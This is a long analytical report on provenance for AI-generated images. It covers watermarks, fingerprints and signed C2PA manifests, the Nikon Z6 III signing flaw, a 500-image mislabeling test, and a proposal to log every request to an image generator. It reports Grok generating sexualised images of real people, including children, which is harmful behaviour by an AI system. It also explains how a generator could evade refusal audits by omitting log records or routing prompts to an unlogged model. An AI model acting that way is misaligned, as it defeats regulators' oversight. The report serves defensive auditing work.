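Cost is a minor obstacle. At the cloud prices in the benchmark, adding TrustMark to ten million one-megapixel pictures a day would cost about $140 in computing, excluding storage. Using watermarks and fingerprints together helps, but not enough to rely on. When Kazempourradi and colleagues tried both on the same altered images, at least one worked for 69% of them.

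### Who can check the answer

If a registry or detector returns a record, the newsroom can verify much of it independently. The record has the generator's signature and perhaps a log receipt. It can also contain the fingerprint, which the newsroom can recompute from its copy if the method is public.

If the search returns "no match", the newsroom has nothing to verify. An inclusion proof cannot show that a search for similar pictures was honest. A generator could disown the picture of the flooded station by deleting only the registry entry that connects its fingerprint with the record, leaving the log untouched. The log would still pass every consistency check, but hardly anyone would find the record. An outsider with a full copy of the log could build a separate index to find it, but only if the log contained the fingerprints.

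Checking a watermark similarly depends on the company that runs the detector. Young and colleagues distinguish private watermarks, which only a small group can read, from restricted ones for trusted partners and public ones that anybody can check. With a public detector, a newsroom doesn't have to rely on the generator. But attackers can study the detector's answers to learn how to remove or forge the mark, so Young and colleagues recommend adding safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens its detector to the public.

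### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues examined how signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints work together. Microsoft commissioned the study, which ran for several months in 2025 and involved specialists in security, AI, policy and the social sciences. The researchers focused on images, audio and video because the methods are less reliable for text. They treated a valid manifest from C2PA, which Microsoft co-founded, as the standard other evidence has to meet.

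| Method | Strength | Weakness | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Gives a detailed history and exposes changes | Easy to remove | Results shown to the public |
| Watermark | Survives most processing | Detection can be wrong, and a forger who learns the method can copy it | Finding a lost manifest |
| Fingerprint | Needs no change to the file | Different pictures can match, and the database is expensive | Manual investigation |

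The team imagined a picture whose generator had signed it online, used all three methods and linked them in its databases. They listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get after various errors and attacks. Twenty gave high confidence that the file was the one the generator had signed and that nobody had changed the signed statements. In 16 of these, the manifest was still in the file and matched it. In the other four, the manifest was missing or did not match, but the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file.

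Both routes depend on an exact hash, so the watermark restores high confidence if a platform has removed the manifest and changed nothing else. If the platform has also recompressed the picture, the watermark may still lead to the right record, but the study rates the result as low confidence because somebody might have edited the content. If logs were searchable by file hash, people could find the record of an unchanged file without a watermark, as long as they knew whose log to search.

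Young and colleagues advise companies to consider showing the public only high-confidence results and giving investigators access to the rest. Under that rule, an ordinary viewer with a recompressed copy of the flooded station would learn nothing, even if the copy's watermark pointed to the generator. The rule protects people from misleading matches, but it doesn't help them in the most common situation. A newsroom could make good use of a weaker result, because a person can compare its copy with the original.

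According to the study, if Microsoft is the signer and both generation and signing happen online, Microsoft can also affirm that the manifest's statements are accurate, though outsiders still have to trust Microsoft on that.

### Reversal attacks

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. Many of them exploit how people interpret a result, without breaking the cryptography.

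A genuine photograph of a flood can acquire an accurate record of a trivial AI edit to a patch of sky. If a checker reports only that AI was involved, viewers may dismiss the whole photograph. Young and colleagues suggest showing where the edit was and, if possible, a small version of the original. That would help viewers see that the edit changed the sky and not the flood.

In the opposite direction, an attacker removes the signals from a generated picture and labels it as a camera photograph. The false label may pass even a careful check until somebody reports the signing certificate and the trust list changes.

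Forgers can also use watermarks and fingerprints to link a picture to the wrong record. A forged watermark on a real photograph can lead to the genuine record of a generated picture. A forger can also alter a picture until its fingerprint matches another picture's, which *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* describes as a way to inherit somebody else's legitimate history. Checking each method against the other makes these attacks harder, as does having a person compare the two pictures.

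### What the registry would reveal

A registry can find every generated picture only if it includes the ones that customers never publish, such as drafts of an advertisement or pictures made to explain an illness to a child. Storing fingerprints instead of the pictures reduces the risk of exposing them, but researchers have reconstructed recognisable images from several common fingerprints, including PDQ. Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that C2PA manifests can contain fingerprints too, so anyone who reads one may learn something about the picture.

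One of the fingerprints tested uses a secret key and is supposed to be meaningless to people without it. It found 51.9% of altered copies, compared with 61.2% for the ordinary version. If only the generator holds the key, an outsider with a full copy of the log cannot build an independent index, and the public must again trust the generator when it reports no match.

Searches can reveal information even when the fingerprints are secure. Someone who has obtained a private picture could use the registry to confirm that it came from a particular service and find out when. If the record included an account number, they might learn who made it. As with OpenAI's checker, the operator would also see which pictures journalists were investigating.

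A watermark system can store less because it needs only the number and the signed record. If the numbers are random, nobody can browse the records by counting upwards. A watermark that identifies only the model needs no registry and protects customers better, but a newsroom cannot use it to find the record made on 5 May.

### Models that run outside any registry

Anyone with a suitable computer can download an image model and run it at home. No company has to see the request or the picture, so none can enter them in a registry. The user can also turn off any step in the software that adds a label or watermark. Young and colleagues conclude that malicious content from open-source models will not carry these disclosures.

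Developers can build a watermark into the model. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite Stable Signature, which retrains the part of the model that produces the final image so that every picture contains the same signature. The signature identifies a version of the model but doesn't record each picture or its date. A user who has the whole model can also retrain or replace the part that produces the image.

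As Young and colleagues described it in January 2026, California's AI Transparency Act will bar platforms that host models from knowingly offering systems without hard-to-remove disclosures, starting in January 2027. The rule could make unmarked models harder to find, but it can't recall copies that people already have.

People who want to deceive have a good reason to choose such models, and a stricter registry strengthens that reason. Investigators then have to rely on software that looks for signs of AI in the picture itself. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, and cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors did much worse. They also warn that as detectors improve, people will trust them more, so each generated picture they miss will do more damage.

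## Genuine signatures on false statements: the Nikon Z6 III and a test with 500 generated images

Even when a newsroom finds the right record and its signature is genuine, the record can be false. Somebody may have deceived the signer about the picture, or the signer may know its origin and omit it. Nikon had to suspend its Content Credentials in 2025 after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign pictures it had not taken. In 2026 a research team signed 500 AI-generated pictures with labels that omitted their origin, and every label passed the signature check.

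### The camera that signed a flying pug

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware 2.00 for its Z6 III camera. Nikon (2025) announced that the camera was its first product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service, which it aimed mainly at news organisations and at creators whose work depends on trust. Photographers could request a certificate through Nikon Imaging Cloud, the company's online service, and load it onto the camera, which then attached a C2PA manifest to each picture. Nikon said that this would let them prove that a photo came from a Nikon camera. The camera did not add manifests to pictures that users edited in the camera, so Nikon had evidently thought about files that were no longer plain photographs.

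In early September, Adam Horshack, a photographer who also writes software, showed that Nikon had overlooked another of the Z6 III's functions, which let the camera sign a picture from elsewhere. He had two Z6 IIIs and had enabled signing on only one. The picture, which showed the words "Hacked by Horshack!" in red, came from the other. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, the signing camera captured no meaningful part of the picture, but the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker accepted the result. Nikon described the signing function as a beta version, though any owner could apply to use it.

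Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reported that the company had suspended the service by the next day. Later that month Horshack got his camera to sign a picture of a pug flying an airliner, which he had made with Google's Gemini. The camera signed a digital copy of the image, not a photograph of it on a screen. The colours were wrong, and Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* quotes him explaining that he had not yet had time to write a proper colour conversion.

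Nikon then emailed everyone who had registered for the service to say that it would invalidate all the certificates it had loaded onto cameras between the launch and the suspension, and that the credentials on pictures signed with them could no longer serve as proof of provenance. A genuine picture that a news photographer had signed on 1 September therefore lost its credentials too. Nikon could not have spared such pictures, because their signatures looked no different from the one on the pug picture.

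According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, Horshack bypassed the cryptographic mechanism without having to crack it. The camera hashed the file correctly and signed the claim with its own key, which nobody had stolen. The mistake came earlier, when the camera's software passed on image data without checking that it came from the camera's own sensor, so a longer key or a stronger hash function would not have prevented it.

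heise online's *Photo news*, a commentary on the affair, argues that weaknesses at the camera make the strength of every later link irrelevant. It also suggests that the practical damage was probably small, because few people used Content Credentials yet.

### A revoked certificate that one checker still accepted

The suspension stopped photographers from loading new certificates, but it did not remove the ones already on cameras. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that a camera could keep signing images until it next connected to Nikon Imaging Cloud, when it lost its certificate. A forger could therefore keep signing by staying offline, even after owners who synchronised their cameras had lost the function.

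Revoking the certificates makes the forger's signatures useless only if software checks for revocation, which C2PA leaves optional. Horshack found that his signed pictures failed when he forced a check, but the available tools did not run one by default. He asked the developers of c2patool, a free program for reading manifests, to change the default. Nikon could not make that change itself because it does not control other organisations' checking software.

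In their paper of 23 April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues show how two conforming checkers assessed an AI-generated image that Horshack had signed with the camera. Adobe Inspect reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit correctly reported it as invalid. Neither reported that Nikon had revoked the certificate, which was the most important reason to distrust the picture.

The date of the revocation is uncertain. Golaszewski and colleagues put it in November 2025, but PetaPixel had already reported in September that Horshack's pictures failed a forced check. Nikon may have revoked the certificates in stages. Either way, Adobe Inspect was still accepting one of them in 2026.

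Nikon promised to announce when the service would resume. It was still disabled on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Nikon released firmware 2.01 on 14 October. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists changes to remote controls, lenses, exposure and autofocus, but none to signing.

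### Controlling what reaches the signer

Horshack suggested that the camera should refuse to sign anything made with the function at fault. That would stop it from signing files made elsewhere, but someone could still display a generated picture on a good screen and photograph it. The camera would sign that photograph, and the signature would correctly record that the camera took it. Sony advertises that its *Camera Authenticity Solution* can detect this by checking that the camera captured a real, three-dimensional subject. As of December 2026, the service covers only still pictures.

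According to the commentary in heise online, photographs of screens are a minor threat because viewers also weigh who took a picture, where and when. Its example is a picture of the US president from an unknown person in a small town, which would have little credibility anyway. This may be true of press photographs with a named author, but it does not help with the Pixel 10's signatures, which deliberately omit the phone owner's identity, or with a picture that an anonymous witness posts during a disaster.

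A forger can exploit a generator's signing software in the same way as a camera's, but may want to pass off a real image as fake. Suppose the software accepts any file from inside the company's network. Someone with access could submit a genuine photograph of a police beating and get back a manifest, with the company's valid signature, that describes it as AI-generated. The police could then cite the manifest to dismiss the photograph. To prevent this, the company could make the signing software accept files only directly from the model and keep evidence of which run produced each one.

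### Five hundred images with two labels

Nikon did not know that its camera was signing false statements. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (March 2026), Nemecek, He and colleagues tested what happens when the signer does know. They generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, an image model that anyone can download, and switched off its built-in watermark. They then hid a 256-bit watermark in each picture with Meta's Pixel Seal method and signed each picture twice, with different manifests.

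| | Honest manifest | Misleading manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Created | Edited |
| Software | Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 | PhotoEditor 2.0 |
| Source type | "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" | None |
| Signing key | The team's own | The same |
| Time-stamp | From DigiCert | From DigiCert |

All 1,000 manifests passed the signature check. The team also submitted one of the pictures to Content Credentials Verify, the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checker. The checker labelled the picture as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest, and as human-edited, with no mention of AI, when it carried the misleading one. Both times it showed a warning that the certificate's issuer was not recognised, because the team had made its own certificate. A dishonest company with a certificate from a recognised issuer would not trigger that warning.

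The misleading manifest leaves out the source type, changes the action, and names a program that did not make the picture. C2PA's implementation guidance requires every standard manifest to record whether the software created the content or opened an existing file, and it requires a source type for newly created content, although Nemecek and colleagues treat disclosure as optional. A generator that signed the misleading manifest would therefore be ignoring the guidance as well as hiding the picture's source, but the checker still displayed the manifest.

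An editing program could follow the guidance and still leave out the AI origin. Suppose someone opens a generated picture, already stripped of its manifest, in a photo editor and brightens it. The program can truthfully record that it opened and edited an existing file. It has no source type to copy, and the standard does not require it to look for a watermark, as Nemecek and colleagues point out. Like Nikon, the program's maker then has its genuine signature on a history it doesn't know is misleading.

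### Comparing the manifest with the watermark

The misleading manifests did not affect the watermarks, so the pictures still contained evidence of their origin. Existing checkers missed the contradiction because manifest checkers ignore watermarks and watermark detectors ignore manifests. The team proposed running both checks and comparing the results, which gives four outcomes:

| Valid manifest? | Watermark found? | What the combination suggests |
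|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing about the picture's origin |
| No | Yes | AI generated the picture, but it has no signed history |
| Yes | No | The manifest is the only evidence, as with a signed photograph |
| Yes | Yes | AI generated the picture, and the manifest either discloses this or contradicts it |

Nemecek and colleagues tried the joint check on seven sets of 500 files. One set had neither mark, one had only the watermark, one had the honest manifest and one had the misleading manifest. For the other three, they altered the watermarked pictures before attaching the misleading manifest. They compressed one set as JPEGs, cropped another by 10% and resized it, and put the last through a simulated screenshot. The joint check classified all 3,500 files correctly.

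The detector counted a watermark as present if it read more than 75% of the 256 bits correctly. It read at least 97.3% correctly in every unaltered picture and at least 90.2% in every altered one. Under these conditions, the method caught all 2,000 misleading manifests.

The reported false-alarm rate of zero is less informative. A false alarm can occur only when a picture has a valid manifest that does not mention AI and the detector finds a watermark that is not there. This could happen with a signed photograph from a real camera, but the test included none. The 1,500 files without misleading manifests either had no manifest or had one that disclosed AI, so the joint check could not have flagged any of them, whatever the watermark detector reported.

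The unmarked pictures provide some indirect evidence. The detector read 50.2% of their bits correctly on average, about what guessing would achieve. If each bit behaves like a fair coin toss, the probability of reading at least 192 of 256 correctly is

P(X ≥ 192) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶

or about one in four quadrillion. False alarms on real photographs should then be extremely rare. But the coin-toss assumption comes from 500 generated pictures, and photographs may behave differently, so a test on signed camera pictures would still be worthwhile.

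The experiment used milder image changes than those that had defeated other watermarks in tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, and nobody tried to remove the watermark. The paper itself mentions a system that won a 2024 contest by redrawing pictures with a generative model, which stripped several kinds of watermark and kept the image quality high.

A missing AI watermark would not make anyone suspicious, because genuine photographs don't have one either. Nemecek and colleagues argue that stripping the watermark leaves a noticeable absence, but they concede this problem when discussing weaker watermarks. If the watermark fails and the misleading manifest remains, even the joint check cannot detect the deception.

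The joint check is most useful when different parties add the watermark and the manifest. In the experiment, the misleading label went onto a picture that already had a watermark, as a dishonest editor might do with a picture from somebody else's model. A generator's operator controls both signals. To pass off the flooded station as a photograph, the operator could leave out the watermark and sign a manifest with the source type "digitalCapture". The joint check would then give the same result as for a genuine signed photograph.

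The picture of the pug might have been easier to catch, because Nikon's camera signed an image that Google's model had made. If the picture originally had Google's SynthID watermark, and the watermark survived Horshack's upscaling and colour conversion, checking the signature and watermark together would have revealed the contradiction.

### A deceived signer and a dishonest one

A viewer who has only the file cannot tell whether the signer was mistaken or lying, but the difference matters for preventing the next false label. Nikon wanted its signatures to be reliable, so when Horshack published his finding, it suspended the service and told its customers. A company that deliberately mislabels its own output already knows about the problem and does not want to revoke its certificate.

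Better checks before signing can protect a signer from deception. A camera can refuse data that did not come from its sensor, and Nemecek and colleagues suggest requiring editing programs to check for a watermark before issuing a manifest. The commentary in heise online proposes that camera makers examine one another's new firmware for such gaps before release, even if this delays a product. None of these checks would stop a dishonest AI company that writes its own signing software. Exposing that company takes evidence it does not control, such as another company's watermark or the testimony of a customer who kept the original request.

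A dishonest signer can also pretend that somebody deceived it. WoSign at first blamed a software bug for its back-dated certificates. A generator caught calling a generated picture a photograph could similarly blame a faulty update or an employee. Horshack's demonstration made Nikon's explanation easy to believe because other people with the same camera could repeat it, but outsiders cannot test a generator's internal software.

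### Putting the false records in a log

If Nikon had recorded every signed picture in a public, append-only log, the pug's record would have named a Nikon Z6 III and given an accurate date in September 2025. Its inclusion proof and every later consistency proof would have worked, and the log would have preserved the false statement as securely as the true ones.

DigiCert had already time-stamped each of the 500 misleading manifests, which gave each false history a reliable date. Logging the manifests would have added another reliable date. If a correction were later added to the log, anyone checking an old copy of the picture offline would still see the original manifest and a valid receipt.

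A log could still have helped Nikon. If checking software had required receipts, Nikon could have stopped issuing them on 5 September, and any signatures that offline cameras made after that would have failed the check. However, photographers working without a connection would have had to wait for their receipts. Nikon could also have used the log to count the pictures that the affected cameras had registered. Dates alone would not have separated the genuine pictures from the rest, because the flaw had existed since the launch on 27 August. Separating them would have required each record to state which camera function produced the picture, in a form that a file made outside the camera could not influence.

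The log is mainly useful as evidence against a dishonest signer. Suppose the company that generated the picture of the flooded station registers it as a photograph on 5 May, in a log that the company does not run. In June, the customer who ordered the picture comes forward with the original request and the file. Without the log, the company could replace its copy of the record with one labelled "AI-generated" and suggest that the customer had forged the other label. The log lets the customer show that a record labelling this exact file a photograph, signed with the company's key, existed on 5 May, before any dispute. The company could still claim that a thief had used its key, but it would have to explain why it had not noticed the entry in a public log for a month.

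The customer's evidence shows that the label is false, and the log shows when the company's key signed it. An investigator could then examine the company's other records, as Mozilla did with WoSign's certificates. If the records contain only hashes, the investigator also needs copies of the pictures. A software bug could explain false labels scattered at random among ten million pictures a day, but not a cluster of them on pictures of one candidate in the week before an election.

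The log would also show what the company did after it was told about the error. If the company receives proof of a false label on 12 June, it may honestly say that it had believed the label until then because of a software error. It can't use that explanation for new pictures logged with the same false label on 20 June.

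## A proposal to log every request to an image generator

A log of pictures omits the requests a company refused, because a refusal produces no file to sign. Outsiders therefore can't use the log to check a company's claim that its model refuses harmful requests. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes that the generator log every request before deciding what to do with it, and then log the result. The paper's main example is the misuse of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X.

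### What happened with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users needed only a picture and a few words to make images of children undressed or in sexualised positions. It also cites an estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

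Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 15 January, Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's statement that it had taken measures to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images. But Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026) notes reports from the same morning that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear. The changes reportedly covered Grok's public replies but not the separate Grok assistant on X.

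Anyone could test the fix by sending Grok a request, but only the company could count how many requests it had refused before and after the fix. A regulator that asked for those figures would have to trust the company's records. Ofcom was still publishing updates on the investigation in October.

### An individual proposal

Kamimura's document is an Internet-Draft, a type of working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the SCITT architecture. It is not a standard, and no IETF working group has adopted it. The current version, dated 24 October 2026, expires in April 2027 unless Kamimura renews it.

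Kamimura founded the VeritasChain Standards Organization, which also promotes a system for keeping verifiable records of automated financial trading. The organization describes itself in *Governance* as a vendor-neutral, non-profit standards body. However, another draft by Kamimura, *Content Provenance Profile (CPP) Core* (2026), lists the author's affiliation as a company, VeritasChain Co., Ltd. The relationship between the organization and the company is unclear, so the claim of neutrality deserves some caution.

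A companion specification, CAP-SRP (Content/Creative AI Profile – Safe Refusal Provenance), covers the same idea in more detail. VeritasChain's *Releases* lists version 0.2.0 on 13 January and version 1.0 on 14 January, two days after Ofcom opened its investigation.

### Two records for each request

Suppose a customer asks at 10:00 for the picture of the flooded station. Before running any safety check, the generator's software writes an ATTEMPT record with a hash of the prompt (the text of the request). The software then checks the request and writes exactly one outcome record, which refers to the ATTEMPT by its number.

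| Record | When the software writes it | Required contents | Optional contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTEMPT | On receiving the request | Hash of the prompt, type of input | Hashes of uploaded pictures and of the account; session, model and content policy |
| GENERATE | After producing the content | Number of the ATTEMPT | Hash of the output |
| DENY | After refusing the request | Number of the ATTEMPT | Type of risk, risk score, reason, whether a person was involved |
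| ERROR | After a technical failure | Number of the ATTEMPT | Error code and message |

Every record also has its own number, a time and the name of the system. The generator signs each record and should register it with a SCITT transparency service, which returns a receipt.

An ATTEMPT and a matching DENY, with their receipts, prove that the company logged a refusal. They don't prove that it refused for a good reason, or that it never made the picture. The customer might have changed one word and succeeded a minute later, and the hashes would not show that the two requests were related.

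The main weakness for labelling media is that the output hash is optional. Without it, the GENERATE record for the flooded station shows only that some request at 10:00 led to some picture. A newsroom with the original file couldn't find the matching record, and the company couldn't use the log to show that it had never recorded making that file.

Anyone who has the exact file and access to the log can use the output hash to look the file up. But the GENERATE record has only one standard field for the hash, so a service that returns four versions of a picture would have to add its own fields to record them all.

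*Why We Need Cryptographic Proof of What AI Refused to Generate* (2026), a post promoting CAP-SRP, suggests linking the picture back to the log by putting the log's address and a hash of the request in the picture's C2PA manifest. That would help a newsroom find the record, unless a platform had stripped the manifest.

### Checking that the numbers balance

Kamimura's central test is the "completeness invariant", the rule that every registered ATTEMPT must have exactly one outcome. If a generator logs 1,000 requests, of which 700 lead to pictures, 280 end in refusals and 20 fail, the numbers balance:

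1,000 = 700 + 280 + 20

An auditor has to match each ATTEMPT to its outcome, because the totals would still agree if one ATTEMPT had two outcomes and another had none. The transparency service leaves this matching to auditors.

The check can catch a careless deletion. If somebody removed 50 GENERATE records from a log of 1,000 attempts but left the matching ATTEMPT records, the auditor would find only 950 outcomes and could identify the 50 requests without one.

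An honest company's log can also fail an audit that covers a single day. A generator that receives ten million requests a day and takes eight seconds to process each has about 900 in progress at midnight, so their ATTEMPTs are logged on one day and their outcomes on the next. Auditors must allow for such delays, which can be much longer when a person reviews the request. During that time, a company can explain a missing outcome by saying it has not decided yet.

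### Leaving out both records

Suppose that 50 of the 700 pictures are sexualised images of real people, and the company leaves both the pictures and the requests for them out of the log. The numbers still balance:

950 = 650 + 280 + 20

An auditor who matches the records one by one will find nothing wrong either, because each remaining ATTEMPT still has its outcome. The company could also log the 50 pictures as refusals, or invent requests and pretend to refuse them. All four logs in the table pass the check.

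| What the company does | Attempts | Generated | Refused | Errors | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs everything truthfully | 1,000 | 700 | 280 | 20 | 28.0% |
| Leaves out 50 pictures and their requests | 950 | 650 | 280 | 20 | 29.5% |
| Logs 50 pictures as refusals | 1,000 | 650 | 330 | 20 | 33.0% |
| Invents 1,000 refused requests | 2,000 | 700 | 1,280 | 20 | 64.0% |

The company can log any subset of its real requests and still pass the check, as long as it logs each request with its outcome, because every ATTEMPT in the log then has exactly one outcome. Even an empty log passes, since 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. Passing the check therefore gives no information about requests that the company never logged.

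*Why We Need Cryptographic Proof of What AI Refused to Generate* compares the check to double-entry bookkeeping. The comparison is good, but bookkeeping has the same weakness as the check, because the books still balance if a shopkeeper pockets a customer's cash and never records the sale.

The company can leave out the 50 pictures unnoticed if it does so before registering their records with an outside service. After that, an auditor with an old root would detect their removal, although the completeness check would still pass. In the October draft, Kamimura acknowledges that the check alone cannot detect the removal.

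### Why log before the safety check?

Requiring a provider to log each request before the outcome is known is supposed to prevent it from choosing which requests to log. The implementation guide *CAP-SRP* (2026) argues that the provider cannot selectively omit requests that will reveal a safety failure, because it cannot know in advance which ones will.

This argument works only if the company registers the ATTEMPT before it knows the result. Kamimura suggests registering daily for basic deployments, within minutes for companies with legal record-keeping duties, and within seconds for the strictest deployments. A company that registers once a day and handles ten million requests in that time could review up to 20 million records, two per request, and delete the pairs it wanted to hide before registering the rest.

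Faster registration reduces this opportunity, but the company still sees the prompt before anyone else. It could run a hidden check, send the risky requests to a copy of the model that keeps no log, and write ATTEMPTs only for the others. An outsider could not detect the check from the log. The timestamps wouldn't reveal it either, because the company's software supplies them.

In the August version of the draft, Kamimura wrote that logging requests first "prevents selective logging". Kamimura withdrew that wording in October and wrote instead that the rule makes selective logging detectable among registered ATTEMPTs, but does not reveal requests that nobody registered.

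Other changes were similar. The August version described one set of practices as suitable for complying with rules such as the EU AI Act, while the October version warns that following those practices does not by itself establish compliance. The proposal belongs to a broader framework, *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), whose subtitle in July described decision trails as "evidentiary-grade". The October draft cites the framework with the word "auditable" instead.

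### The promotional claims

The project's publicity makes much stronger claims than the current draft. *Why We Need Cryptographic Proof of What AI Refused to Generate* promises "No gaps. No tampering", says "You cannot cheat the math", and lists the completeness check as the answer to selective logging. VeritasChain calls the check a "mathematical guarantee that all attempts have recorded outcomes" and claims that it prevents omission attacks. The press release *CAP-SRP v0.1.0 released* claims that the check detects missing records in any time window.

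Kamimura's draft contradicts these claims. It states that the method cannot by itself detect an AI system that bypasses logging, and that it offers no protection if the generator colludes with the operator of the transparency service. A company that ran its own transparency service would not need an outside colluder. It could also show different versions of the log to different people, known as a split view, which is why Kamimura suggests registering records with several services and anchoring them publicly.

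The two also make different assumptions about how far the company might cheat. The promotional post claims that CAP-SRP is designed to handle hostile AI providers. The draft treats the AI system as "partially trusted", meaning Kamimura expects it to log events but allows for bugs and break-ins. That assumption is reasonable for a company that wants to catch its own mistakes, but too generous for a regulator investigating a company that may have something to hide.

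The post supports its claims with two demonstrations on a short log. One changes a refusal into a generated picture, and the other deletes an ATTEMPT but leaves its refusal in place. The checking software catches both, but the attacker doesn't recompute the hashes or sign the records again in either case, as a generator with its own key could. The post also includes no test that deletes an ATTEMPT together with its outcome.

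It also claims that invented requests would fail because "the signature won't verify". This is true if an outsider invents them, but the generator can sign invented requests with its own key.

Nobody outside the project appears to use the system yet. In October, Kamimura knew of no external implementation of the draft or CAP-SRP, and reported that no regulator, court or auditor had accepted a package of these records as evidence. VeritasChain has published its own proof of concept, but nobody has assessed it against the draft. VeritasChain cites "independent consolidated research" for its claim that CAP-SRP is the first specification of its kind, though being first would not show that the design is secure. There seems to be no published security analysis by anyone outside the project. The IETF's SCITT working group commented on earlier versions, particularly on whether the proposal fell within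 its remit, but did not review their security.

### What a regulator could learn from the log

Suppose a company had been registering its image generator's records with an independent service since early December 2025, each within minutes of its creation. When Ofcom wrote to the company on 5 January, it would already have committed itself to daily totals of requests, pictures and refusals. It could not improve those figures by deleting pictures afterwards. It could add invented refusals dated December, but the service would record that it received them in January, and the gap would show that they were backdated, as it did with WoSign's certificates.

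The log would therefore prevent the company from changing what it had already admitted. If the company later told Ofcom that it had refused 90% of requests to undress people, the regulator could compare that figure with the records from December. If the records included the optional policy field, the regulator could also see when the company claimed to have introduced stricter rules, and whether logged refusals rose on the same day.

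Omitting a request from the log would also become riskier for the company. Suppose its practice was to log the hash of every output, and a victim produced an original file that could be shown to come from its model. A missing entry would then be evidence that the log was incomplete. If the log listed the request as refused, the file would show that the record was false. In both cases, the proof would come from outside the company. Kamimura also mentions attestation, a hardware-based check of which software is running, but says this would not prove that the company had logged every request.

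Even an honest log can be hard to interpret. *Why We Need Cryptographic Proof of What AI Refused to Generate* simulates what regulators might have seen if Grok had kept one. In the simulation, about 40% of 1,000 requests are harmful, and the broken safety filter stops 5% of those, giving 19 refusals. After the fix, the filter stops 95%, and refusals rise to 378. The post treats the original 1.9% refusal rate as an obvious warning sign.

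But a good filter could produce the same rate. If only 2% of requests were harmful and the filter stopped 95% of them, it would also refuse 19 in every 1,000:

0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019

In the simulation, about 380 harmful requests get through, compared with only one with the good filter. A regulator couldn't use the log to tell these cases apart, because the type of risk appears only in DENY records. When the filter fails to recognise a harmful request, the software logs it as an ordinary GENERATE. The regulator would have to examine the prompts or the pictures, and the log contains neither.

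A falling refusal rate could likewise mean either that the filter has become weaker or that people have heard about the fix and stopped asking.

### Can hashes keep the prompts private?

Kamimura forbids storing the original prompts, partly so that the log doesn't become a collection of harmful material. But a hash hides a prompt only if nobody can guess the prompt. Prompts are often short and predictable, so anyone with a copy of the log could hash likely ones and look for matches.

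For example, someone could combine 10,000 names with 1,000 ways of asking for a nude picture. Hashing all ten million prompts would take less than twelve seconds on one core of the laptop processor used for the earlier estimates. A match would reveal that somebody had asked for a nude picture of a particular person, and when. If the record also contained an unprotected hash of the customer's account name, the name would be just as easy to guess.

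Kamimura recommends restricting access to the records, limiting the number of searches and deleting records after a time. All of these make the log less useful to outsiders. Deleting records conflicts with an append-only log, and independent auditors need a full copy to match every ATTEMPT with its outcome. A limit on searches would not slow anyone who already had such a copy.

The CAP-SRP guide has a stronger protection called a salt, a secret random value of 32 bytes that the software adds to a prompt before hashing it. This makes guessing the prompt impractical. The draft does not require a salt, and the example code in *Why We Need Cryptographic Proof of What AI Refused to Generate* hashes prompts and account names without one.

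Salts also give the company more control over what auditors can find. Suppose a woman complains to the regulator that somebody asked for a nude picture of her, and she provides the exact prompt. Under the guide's procedure, the company discloses the salt, and the regulator hashes the prompt with it and searches for a match. If the company supplies the salt from a different session, the search finds nothing.

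The guide tries to prevent false salts by having the company publish a commitment to each one, a hash that reveals nothing about the salt but lets others check it later. The regulator can then verify that a salt belongs to a particular record, but may not know which record to ask about. To be certain that a prompt isn't in a day's log, the regulator would need the salts for every request that day. Trying all ten million salts would take only seconds, but the regulator could then also test guesses about every other customer's requests.

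Hashes of uploaded photographs involve a similar trade-off. If the hashes were public and unsalted, the woman could hash her own profile picture and find out whether anybody had submitted that exact file, but so could anyone else who had downloaded the picture.

The guide also recommends destroying the salt when a customer asks the company to erase personal data. The record stays in the log and the completeness check still passes, but nobody can connect the record with a prompt. A dishonest company could destroy the salts for its most damaging sessions and claim that customers had requested it. If the company had to log each destruction with a date and a reason, a regulator could at least see whether it had destroyed an unusual number of salts just after a complaint.

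## Outside checks on a generator that signs its own records

A generator that is supposed to log every request runs the logging software itself, so outsiders cannot see a request that the software skips. Kamimura wrote in the August draft that preventing omissions completely would require something outside the proposal, such as protected hardware. Outsiders could also take over some of the generator's roles, demand a mathematical proof of how it made each picture, or send it test requests.

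### Giving the clock, the log and the key to others

Suppose the generator of the flooded station hires three firms. A time-stamping authority dates each record, a log operator stores it, and a key custodian signs it. The custodian keeps the signing key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs hashes on request and never releases the key.

| Outside firm | What the generator can no longer do alone | What it can still do |
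|---|---|---|
| Time-stamping authority | Back-date a record | Pass off an old picture as new |
| Log operator | Change or remove a logged record | Leave a picture out |
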